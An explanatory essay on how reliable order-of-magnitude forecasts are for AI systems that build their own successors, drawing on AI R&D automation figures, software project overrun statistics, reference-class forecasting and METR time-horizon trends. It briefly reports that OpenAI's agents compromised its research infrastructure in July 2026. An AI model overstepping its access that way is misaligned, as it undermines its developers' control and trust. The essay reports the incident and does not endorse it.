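# AI systems that build their own successors: how reliable are order-of-magnitude estimates of when they will arrive?

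## What an AI system that builds its successor is, and what a schedule for it claims

A self-bootstrapping AI system is one that does most of the work of building a better successor. AI companies already hand part of that work to their models, and some of the largest intend to hand over much more. An older term, recursive self-improvement, usually refers to the extreme case, in which a system designs and develops its successor on its own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its mid-2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was "not inevitable".

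Forecasters have published dates for when AI systems will build their own successors. Since nobody has finished such a project before, it is sensible to aim for an order-of-magnitude estimate, meaning one that should be right to within a factor of about ten. Many published dates are hard to hold even to this loose standard, because it is unclear which event they refer to.

### The development loop

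A current AI model is a very large set of numbers that a training program adjusts until the model does well at predicting text and solving problems. Developers build a better model by repeating a series of steps. Someone proposes a change, such as a new way of filtering the training data, and someone writes the code for the change and a test of it. The team runs the experiment, usually on a small model because training a full-sized one can take months. They then check whether the model improved or a bug inflated its score. Changes that pass this check go into training the next model, which helps with the following round. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar process and warns that a failure at any one step can hold up the whole loop, a point forecasters tend to skip.

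*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and development and rates how much AI now contributes to each. It is named after O\*NET, the US database that breaks occupations into tasks. The tasks fall into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate), and the ratings run from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning that a person makes a high-level request, then supervises and approves.

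Anthropic has since rated its own work on this scale, as part of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that the 26% was for August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above but none had reached level 5 (吕, 2026, *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*). In one example of a led task, an engineer gave Claude the failure report from a data pipeline that had failed overnight and told it to fix the problem. Claude read the logs, found the cause, wrote and tested a repair, reran the pipeline and wrote up what it had done. Anthropic concedes that the line between collaborating and leading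 is subjective. A small change in how a task is done can move it across that line and change the headline figure a lot, so the jump from less than 1% to 26% probably makes the change look more abrupt than it was.

AI is strongest in the middle of the loop. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026. When told to make a small training program run as fast as possible, Claude models achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic points out that the multiple depends on how much slack the starting code has, so that comparison is more informative than the multiple itself. AI's record in the middle of the loop is still uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research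 tasks of two to four hours unaided, and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed about three quarters of the time at complex code for inference, which means running a finished model for its users.

People still do most of the work of choosing what to try and judging the results. The strongest evidence that AI can choose what to try is an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. Its researchers gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000 in computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric,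 and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

A second test measured judgment directly. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had steered a session in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On a separate set of moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The second figure seems to me the one to remember, or at least one that forecasters should quote alongside the first.

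At OpenAI, very little of what agents wrote in the first eight months of 2026 was high-level planning, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People there still set priorities and decide whether to scale up a model.

How far this is from a self-bootstrapping system depends on how much the work still done by humans contributes to progress. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas come years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental work that AI now does well: scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The opposing view is that most of the value in research comes from choosing the right problem, so a system that can't do this remains a fast assistant. The available measurements are consistent with both views.

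### From Good's argument to company programmes

The idea of an AI system that builds its successor is about as old as the field. In 1964 I. J. Good, an early computer scientist and a contemporary of Alan Turing, argued roughly that a machine that surpassed any human at every intellectual activity would also surpass people at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one again. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'," Good wrote. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage at the start of its account of an expert workshop.

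The argument does not support the word "unquestionably". It establishes that a better designer exists at each round, but not how long a round takes or whether each improvement is harder to find than the last, and a schedule depends on both. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, another pioneer of the field, considered the case in which the rate of growth itself rises as the system improves, which in theory leads to infinite growth in finite time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that in real systems, friction usually slows such growth into an S-shaped curve well before that. Nobody knows at what point AI research would slow in this way.

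Good also started from a machine already above human level. The companies are starting below that level, with systems that do parts of the job, and they have set target dates. OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026. This system would carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it met that goal, and its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

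Experts disagree about where such programmes lead. Toner and colleagues describe a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that drew people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Those with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to a high degree of automation and the other expecting slower progress and an early plateau. Some observers compared AI research tools to spreadsheets replacing paper. Toner and colleagues found that the camps hold different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not change either camp's view.

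### Software-only improvement

AI improves through more computing power or better software. Software here means nearly everything apart from the chips, including the model's structure, the training method, the data and the tools around the model. Software-only improvement is progress from better algorithms, code and training methods on the hardware already available. It should be forecast separately because new chips need factories and power supplies, while a better training method can be used as soon as someone has tested it.

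Genewein and colleagues give rough annual growth rates for three contributors to AI progress. Computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Multiplied together, these come to a little over 11, which they round down to tenfold a year. Software alone accounts for only the threefold growth. Over three years, the combined rate gives a factor of 1,000 and the software rate a factor of 27, so a forecaster who extends the combined trend and calls the result software-only progress would overestimate that progress about 37-fold.

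The software rate is uncertain. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months, or fourfold a year, and Genewein and colleagues cite a recent estimate of sixfold. After five years of compounding, threefold and sixfold annual growth differ by a factor of 32.

Hardware still matters when progress is "software-only". A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and each new generation of model may take months to train. Forethought treats these as the two main obstacles to a runaway software loop and thinks that more efficient experiments could get around them. It is hard to separate software progress from hardware progress in past data. For example, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting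 in January 2025, but its computing power also grew a lot over that period.

### What a forecaster has to state

Whether the claim "AI will be doing most of the work of building AI by 2028" comes true depends on how the work is measured. AI accounted for most of the code merged at Anthropic by May 2026. In August, Claude led 26% of the work there, but the share it did with little or no human involvement was zero. A forecaster who has not chosen one of these measures can claim to be right at almost any time.

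Two milestones avoid this problem by describing a choice a company would make. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A company could reach either milestone without laying anyone off, because the choice is hypothetical. The second milestone probably comes later because it includes choosing and judging, which AI is still weak at, whereas the first covers only engineering.

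Both differ from OpenAI's target for March 2028, which is a system that works under human supervision, and from the threshold in Forethought's analysis, which is AI that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Two forecasters whose dates are three years apart may therefore agree completely about what will happen and only be using different definitions.

A schedule should also state its starting point, which is how much AI already accelerates research. In autumn 2026 the independent evaluator METR assessed this at Anthropic. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from the published version, saying it could help competitors. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence had several plausible readings even for those who saw it. Forecasters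 outside the companies therefore have to start from a level of acceleration that even insiders cannot determine precisely.

People use "faster" for two different quantities. Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they produce with it. Research speed-up is how many times faster overall AI progress is than it would be without AI's help. Uplift is larger because overall progress is also limited by things that faster researchers can't speed up, such as the supply of computing power for experiments. In March 2026, staff on Anthropic's research teams guessed that AI had multiplied their output by about four. That was an estimate of uplift, so a forecaster who used it as the speed-up would predict too early a date.

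A schedule also depends on conditions. Forethought's analysis assumes that companies keep pursuing their own short-term interests and that nobody coordinates a slowdown. That is reasonable as long as the forecaster states it, because the assumption can fail. In July 2026, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Further restrictions in August cut the computing power going to its most advanced class of models by 59% in a week, though other models took up about 85% of what that freed. This was clearly a slowdown for one line of models, but it's harder to say whether it was one for the company's research as a whole. Forecasters who assume "no deliberate slowdown" should specify which kind they mean.

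Last, a figure in years can measure effort, elapsed time or distance to a calendar date. In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. That figure measures effort, while the elapsed time was at most a few weeks. Converting elapsed time into a calendar date also requires a start date and some allowance for waiting, because adding agents does not shorten a three-month training run.

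### Reading the number

Even a well-specified date may be a mode, a median or a mean. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The mean is the average of all possible years, weighted by their probability. For arrival times these usually differ, because an event cannot happen earlier than now but can happen very late.

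A made-up example shows how much the mode, median and mean of one forecast can differ. Suppose a forecaster considers ten scenarios equally likely, with the milestone arriving after 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10, 20 and 45 years. The mode is two years, the median four and a half, and the mean ten. Each accurately summarizes the same opinion. If the forecaster thinks there is some chance that the milestone never arrives, the mean has no finite value, which is a good reason to ask for the median.

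The best-known forecast in this area, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), ran into this confusion. It tells a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Seven months after publishing it, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Anyone who read the title as "probably by 2027" had therefore overestimated how likely they thought that was.

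The error factor measures how wrong a forecast turned out to be. It is the ratio between the actual and estimated durations, the larger divided by the smaller, so it is always at least 1. If a two-year estimate has an error factor of at most 3, the actual duration is between eight months and six years. An order-of-magnitude estimate allows an error factor of up to 10, which widens the range to between about ten weeks and twenty years. For a forecast made in December 2026, that means any time from February 2027 to the end of 2046.

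A ratio measures errors in durations better than a difference does, because a one-year error is minor in a thirty-year estimate but large in a two-month one. However, the ratio depends on when the forecast is made. If a forecaster predicts in January 2027 that a milestone will arrive in January 2029, and it arrives in January 2033, the estimate was two years and the actual wait was six, so the error factor is 3. If someone makes the same prediction in January 2028, the estimate is one year and the actual wait is five, so the error factor is 5, even though the predicted and actual dates haven't changed.

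## How late software projects have run

People usually check a new schedule against a base rate, meaning how comparable schedules turned out. In about four decades of records, the typical software project took roughly a quarter longer than planned. That is an error factor of about 1.25, which hardly matters in an order-of-magnitude estimate. A minority of projects ran far later, and most projects that were never finished are missing from the records.

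### Surveys and their averages

*A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) compared ten surveys that first appeared between 1984 and 2002. Between 60% and 80% of projects overran their budget, their schedule or both, and the average overrun in effort and cost was 30–40%. Only one survey measured how long the delays were. Of its 72 American projects, 65% finished late and 4% early, and the measured schedule overrun was 22%. None of the ten used a random sample, and many relied on managers to report their own overruns, so the true figures may be higher.

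Jørgensen (2014), in *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, put the average overrun at around 30% and found that accuracy had changed little since the 1980s. Researchers had produced many formal estimation models in that time, but most companies still relied on expert judgment, which seemed on average to be more accurate than the models.

Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, give several reasons to distrust the average cost overrun of 189% that the Standish Group, an American consultancy, reported in 1994. Government reports and research papers repeated the figure for years, and one project review cited it to argue that an overrun of 146% was not that bad. The Standish Group never clearly defined the measure. In some descriptions projects cost 189% more than the estimate, and in others they cost 189% of the estimate, which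 is an overrun of 89%. The average leaves out successful projects and may count those that came in under budget as having no overrun. The survey also asked IT executives to "share failure stories", which would not produce a representative sample of projects.

When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how the Standish Group had chosen its projects, the company answered that telling them would be like giving away its business. Its later surveys reported average cost overruns of 142% for 1996, 69% for 1998 and 43% for 2002. That fall is much more likely to be due to better sampling than to better estimating.

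### The typical project and the tail

The average overrun of 30% is not typical of individual projects. In *Overspend?* (2012), Budzier and Flyvbjerg studied 1,355 public-sector IT projects with an average budget of $130 million and an average duration of 35 months. The typical project stayed on budget and took 24% longer than planned. But 18% overran their budgets by more than a quarter, compared with the fewer than 1% expected under the bell curve that most risk models assume.

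The typical cost overrun of zero is weaker evidence of good estimating than it looks, because a project can spend less simply because its budget was cut. Budzier and Flyvbjerg also found that half of public IT projects had their budgets cut over the previous four years, by an average of 75%.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) later covered 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. Overruns and underruns were about equally common, which contradicts the older surveys. The sample may explain part of the difference, because only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to take part, and firms that keep good records and are willing to share them probably run their projects better than most.

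The gap between the median and the mean comes from a power-law tail. In a bell curve, such as that of human height, each step away from the average makes cases rarer at an accelerating rate, and nobody is three times as tall as the average person. In a power-law tail, doubling the size always cuts the number of cases by the same factor, however far out one goes. Above some threshold x₀, the share of cases larger than x is

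(x / x₀)^−(α − 1)

where α describes how quickly the tail thins out, and a lower α means a fatter tail. For cost ratios, Flyvbjerg and colleagues estimated a threshold of 2.0 and an α of 2.3. The formula then implies that of the projects costing more than twice their estimate, about 41% cost more than four times the estimate and 5% more than twenty times. The real tail was fatter still for ratios above ten.

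An average taken from such data depends heavily on which extreme cases are in the sample. One small workflow project was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, which alone adds about six percentage points to the average overrun of all 4,677 projects. With an α of 2.3, a sample ten times larger should contain a worst case about six times worse, so the largest overrun on record is a poor guide to the largest one possible. When α is between 2 and 3, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. When α is below 2, which fits part of the cost tail, the mean is infinite too.

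Delays have a thinner tail. For the 962 projects with schedule data, Flyvbjerg and colleagues estimated a threshold of 1.08 and an α of 3.3. If that fit is right, then among projects more than 8% late, about one in four takes over twice as long as planned, one in ten over three times as long, and one in 170 over ten times as long. The last figure is a long extrapolation from fewer than a thousand projects, but it bears most directly on order-of-magnitude estimates. If schedules for building an AI successor were as reliable as those for ordinary software projects, nearly all of them would be right to within a factor of ten.

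*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found that large cost overruns also came with much smaller delays in an earlier sample of 1,471 projects. The average cost overrun in that sample was 27%, but one project in six was an extreme outlier.

| Projects | Cost overrun | Schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 72 US projects, in Moløkken and Jørgensen | 34% (median) | 22% |
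| 1,355 public projects, in Budzier and Flyvbjerg | 0% (typical) | 24% (typical) |
| The 18% of these that were cost outliers | 130% (typical) | 41% (typical) |
| One in six of the 1,471 projects, in Flyvbjerg and Budzier | 200% (average) | almost 70% |

Correcting a date with a cost figure from the bottom two rows would overstate the delay about threefold. One plausible reason that costs overrun more than schedules is that a project in trouble can add staff, which raises the cost but limits the delay.

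### Why estimates come out too low

The best-known cause of late projects is the planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in 1979. People expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 Canadian students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would submit them. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Their predictions for the case where everything went as poorly as it possibly could averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met their own worst-case date. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true delay was longer.

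Students who predicted a later date still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77, so multiplying every prediction by the same factor would have removed much of the error. In further experiments, Buehler and colleagues had people think aloud as they predicted. The participants mostly described how the coming work would go and rarely mentioned earlier projects. When the researchers told them to connect their past experience with the prediction, the bias disappeared.

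Some overruns arise because developers and managers mean different things by "estimate". In *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen had 423 developers estimate four tasks and then asked what they had meant by the word. Of these, 37% meant the effort needed if they met no major problems, or almost none, 27% meant the most likely effort, and only 5% meant the median, which the actual effort is as likely to exceed as not. A manager who takes a no-problems estimate for a median will see an overrun even when the developer has judged the work correctly.

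Another cause is anchoring, which Jørgensen, in the 2014 review, calls perhaps the strongest source of misleading estimates. People who hear the client's budget or hoped-for date beforehand tend, without noticing, to give an estimate too close to it. Researchers have found no reliable way to undo the effect, so the advice is to keep such numbers away from whoever makes the estimate. That advice is hard to follow in AI forecasting, where most people have heard several well-known predictions before they make their own.

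Buehler and colleagues point out that promoters of large public works may deliberately understate the cost and time to win approval. But competition can produce overruns even if everyone is honest. Suppose five bidders' estimates scatter around the true cost with a standard deviation of 20%. The lowest will on average be about 23% too low, and a client who accepts it will see an overrun of about 30%. This fits Jørgensen's finding that underestimation is strongest where suppliers compete on price. In-house projects show no tendency to underestimate, and sometimes overestimate. An AI company's internal planning date may therefore be more trustworthy than a date it announces while competing for investors.

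### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecaster could allow for all this by giving a range, but people's ranges are usually too narrow. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken searched more than 100 industrial projects for records of each activity's estimated minimum and maximum effort and the effort it actually took. Three projects had usable records. Their developers had been asked for ranges that were very likely to contain the actual effort, but the ranges contained it for 33%, 44% and 21% of activities in the three projects respectively.

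The same researchers gave 20 professionals the specification of a project that their company had already completed in about 2,400 hours. All 20 best guesses were too low, and only two of the 20 "90% sure" ranges contained the real figure. Both came from engagement managers, who deal with contracts and clients, and none came from the developers and project managers, who knew the technology best. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the developers missed because they relied on detailed lists of steps, which leave out any step the developer didn't think of.

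People asked for a range at a given confidence level seem to choose one that feels reasonable and pay little attention to the percentage. This may be a simpler explanation than overconfidence for why their ranges are too narrow. In *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, Jørgensen split 62 developers into two groups and asked one for 98% ranges and the other for 80% ranges. Judging by past errors, the 98% ranges should have been about 2.5 times as wide as the 80% ranges, but they were only about a tenth wider. In earlier work by Jørgensen, "90%" or "almost sure" ranges typically contained the result only 60–70% of the time.

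Developers also have a social reason to give narrow ranges. One told Jørgensen and colleagues that others would read a very wide range as "a total lack of competence". In one of the three industrial projects, the ranges would have had to be more than eight times as wide to contain 90% of the results, and a manager would probably not have accepted that.

### Reference-class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished between predicting how long a project will take by working out how it will unfold (the inside view) and by looking at how long similar projects usually take (the outside view). Reference-class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, from the Project Management Institute, describes the version that Kahneman and Dan Lovallo proposed in 2003. The forecaster collects a reference class of similar projects, works out the distribution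 of the quantity of interest, and compares the new project with it. Flyvbjerg simplified this by comparing predicted with actual costs across a large sample to get a correction for new estimates.

In an invented example, a company announces in January 2027 that a system will be ready in 24 months, in January 2029. A forecaster finds ten finished projects that seem comparable and divides each one's actual duration by its estimate. The ratios are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.5 and 4.0. Their median is 1.25, so the corrected median forecast is 30 months, or July 2029.

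The same ten ratios also give a range. They leave eleven gaps, with one below the lowest ratio, nine between neighbours, and one above the highest. If the new project is like the others, its ratio is equally likely to fall into any of these gaps, so the chance that it lands between the lowest and the highest is 9 in 11, or about 82%. In dates, that range runs from autumn 2028 to January 2035. This class of projects supports a range of more than six years, though few people would attach one that wide to a two-year plan.

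The procedure works only as well as the choice of class. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a study of 106 software projects at a single company, which took twice as long as estimated on average and nearly seven times as long in the worst case. Using that company's average as the correction would move the example's date to January 2031. A forecaster who used single programming tasks as the class would get a different answer, since Shape of Code's *Over/under estimation factor for 'most estimates'* (2022) puts most time estimates for such tasks within a factor of two, a rule of thumb that its author admits involves some personal interpretation. The forecaster can also easily spoil the result at the last step, when adjusting for ways in which the new project differs from the class, because everyone can think of reasons why their own project will go better.

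### Whether the record applies to AI that builds AI

Most of the projects in these samples aimed to build a kind of system that already existed elsewhere, such as one for supply chains or human resources. Nobody has yet built an AI system that builds its own successor, and a plan to build one in two years assumes that current methods are good enough.

The records also leave out most failures. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no data on terminated projects, because organizations rarely track how those end. Budzier and Flyvbjerg describe one such project, a £1 billion contract that a British government agency and the post office company awarded in 1996 to change how 17 million people received their benefits. The two organizations abandoned it in May 1999, when the latest forecast put it three years behind schedule. An abandoned project has no actual duration, so it has no error factor and drops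 out of the statistics. Adding two such projects to the example above raises the median ratio only from 1.25 to 1.4, but because two of the twelve projects now never finish, no range with an upper limit can reach 82% any more.

There are other reasons to expect research towards an unsolved goal to run later than the record suggests. Public projects that the people involved described as unique were three times as likely to become extreme cost outliers. This is the most relevant evidence on novelty, but it is still indirect, because participants themselves judged whether their projects were unique and some may have used the label as an excuse. In the same sample, about a quarter of standard software projects became outliers, compared with 18% of custom-built ones, so new code is not in itself the problem.

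Dependence between parts may matter more. Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated a system of 300 components in which problems in one component spread to those connected to it, and the simulated overruns had a power-law tail much like the real one. They did not test this explanation on actual projects. If it holds, AI developers should worry, since a failure at one step of their loop can also delay the rest.

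AI projects could finish earlier than the record of old software projects suggests, because people did nearly all the work in those projects. If AI agents do more of it each year, a schedule based on today's working speed will be too long. A research company also has more freedom than a contractor, who must deliver the system in the specification. The company can try several approaches and needs only one to succeed, although this helps less if all the approaches lack the same necessary idea.

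AI agents tend to overestimate how long a task will take them, the reverse of the planning fallacy seen in people. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how long they would need for each of 222 tasks, mostly in coding, computer use and research, and then timed them on separate runs without a limit. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated its time on 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 66% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 63%. Their estimates were typically off by factors of 3.8, 2.9 and 2.6 respectively, so they were no more accurate than people.

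The agents' overestimates don't show that AI projects will finish early. The timer stopped when the agent decided it was done, whether or not it had solved the task, whereas a research project isn't finished until something works. Most of the runs were also short, with median times of 6 to 13 minutes, and earlier research that Jørgensen and colleagues cite found that people, too, tend to overestimate the time small software tasks take but underestimate it for large ones. The agents' forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, with no sign that they began to underestimate the longer tasks, but nobody knows whether this pattern holds for work that takes months.

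Giving agents more time isn't a safe remedy either. Jørgensen warns that overly high estimates can lower productivity, in line with Parkinson's law that work expands to fill the time available. A separate part of *AgentTime*, in which agents were told how long to work, found something similar. When given about sixteen times as long for the same tasks, GPT-6 Astra worked about twelve times as long but scored higher on only 23% of them. In 14 of 158 runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed, it appeared to finish and then sat idle.

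One possible reason for the poor forecasts is that a language model has no built-in sense of time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that a model processes text and does not observe the seconds passing. Agents can check a clock to see how long they have been working, but a forecast also requires knowing how much work is left.

Research on how to estimate effort for whole teams that use agents is at an early stage. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, points out that the standard estimation models all treat effort as human labour, and proposes one that adds up the costs of the AI model, human oversight and infrastructure. The proposed model's constants have no values yet, and nobody has tested it on real projects. El-Ramly also cites evidence that repeated runs of the same task can differ up to 30-fold in the number of tokens (units of text) processed. Token counts don't measure working time,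 but with that much variation even an order-of-magnitude estimate of one task's computing cost can fail.

*An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents discuss estimates with human developers. Participants reported that they trusted the agents and that the discussion helped them reach consensus. Averaging several estimates improves accuracy when they are independent, but in a discussion everyone else can easily anchor on an agent's estimate.

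None of these studies follows a large project built by agents from first estimate to delivery, so forecasters have no matching reference class. For the parts of AI development that are ordinary engineering, adding a quarter to the planned time is a sensible correction. For the unsolved parts, a forecaster should separately state the chance that the planned approach doesn't work at all, because multiplying the planned time can't account for it. Any expected speed-up from AI also needs its own estimate, since past overruns provide no information about it. The companies' targets offer very little evidence so far, since OpenAI itself defined the research-intern goal it says it met.

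## Estimating a date by extending a measured trend

Most forecasters account for how fast AI is improving by choosing a measure of AI ability, fitting a line through past results and extending it to the level they think the milestone requires. They usually use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, concede that the measure has flaws but still consider it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will take over coding.

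### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering and research, and times people with relevant expertise as they do them. In the original set, the tasks took people anywhere from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve is S-shaped, starting near 100% for very short tasks and falling towards zero for very long ones:

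p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b describes how steeply that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, p(t) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. METR estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two horizons imply a b of about 0.8, and the formula then gives GPT-5 a 23% chance of completing a ten-hour task. A user who needs an 80% success rate is limited to tasks about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

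The 80% horizon is less informative than it looks. METR (2026) points out that the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and bottom separately. If a model improves at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not become worse at any task.

The human time in a time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI spends on it. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates that models in METR's early 2025 data were roughly five times faster than people on average.

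### From a horizon to a date

In November 2026, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tasks as taking about a working week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

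If the doubling time stays constant, the wait for any longer horizon is

months left = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Suppose the milestone requires a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. That is 74 times the current 27 hours, or 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, these take about 22 months, so the forecast date is autumn 2028. A target of one work-month, or 167 hours, needs only 2.6 doublings, which take about nine months and give a date around September 2027.

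If the milestone really requires ten work-years rather than one, reaching it takes another 3.3 doublings, which delays the date by only 12 months. If the target of one work-year was right but the doubling time returns to seven months, its average from 2019 to early 2025, the wait grows from 22 months to 43. The wait is proportional to the doubling time but depends only logarithmically on the target and the current horizon. At the shorter doubling time, whether a model's true horizon is 20 hours or 30 therefore changes the estimate by about two months.

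*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much both inputs depend on METR's human timings. METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact, although some tasks had few successful attempts and others had none. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. By the formula, a factor of 2.3 in the horizon shifts the estimated date by about four months, and a 10% change in the doubling time shifts it by about two months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

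The past doubling time is thus fairly well established, at least for a given set of tasks and a given period, but it changes with the set. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which would cut the 22 months to 18. The November figure is back up to 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

It is harder to know whether the fast pace will last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that it comes from companies rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, and that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of the total. The November figures show no slowdown yet. If the current pace lasts one more year and the doubling time then returns to seven months, the trend will reach one work-year in 32 months, in the summer of 2029.

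All these dates are well within a factor of ten of each other. For the milestone to take ten times as long as the 22-month estimate, the doubling time would have to average three years from now on. An order-of-magnitude estimate can therefore be right despite large errors in any of the three inputs, provided that some horizon on METR's tasks corresponds to the milestone.

### Why horizons are getting harder to measure

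METR needs tasks that a model often fails in order to find the task length at which it fails half the time, and it is running short of them. Cotra (2026), writing from inside METR in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and had often guessed how long the long ones would take a person.

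New long tasks are expensive to time. If two specialists each do 50 tasks that take 32 hours, the work takes 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. With tasks that take one work-month, it would take more than eight work-years. If the trend above continues, models will reach tasks of that length in 2027.

Because METR has so few long tasks, its results depend more on how it analyses the data. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The lower horizons alone would delay the estimated date by about a month, but the correction also makes the trend slightly less steep because it affects recent models most.

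Replacing the tasks creates a different problem, because an hour on one set isn't necessarily as hard as an hour on another. The January update lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. A change of tasks may also have affected the November results. Extending the trend from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, at a doubling time of 3.6 months, gives almost 70 hours by November, but the best result on the new tasks was 27 hours. Opus 4.6's wide interval could account for the whole difference, but so could harder tasks. A forecaster who draws a line through results from both sets may therefore be measuring the change of tasks.

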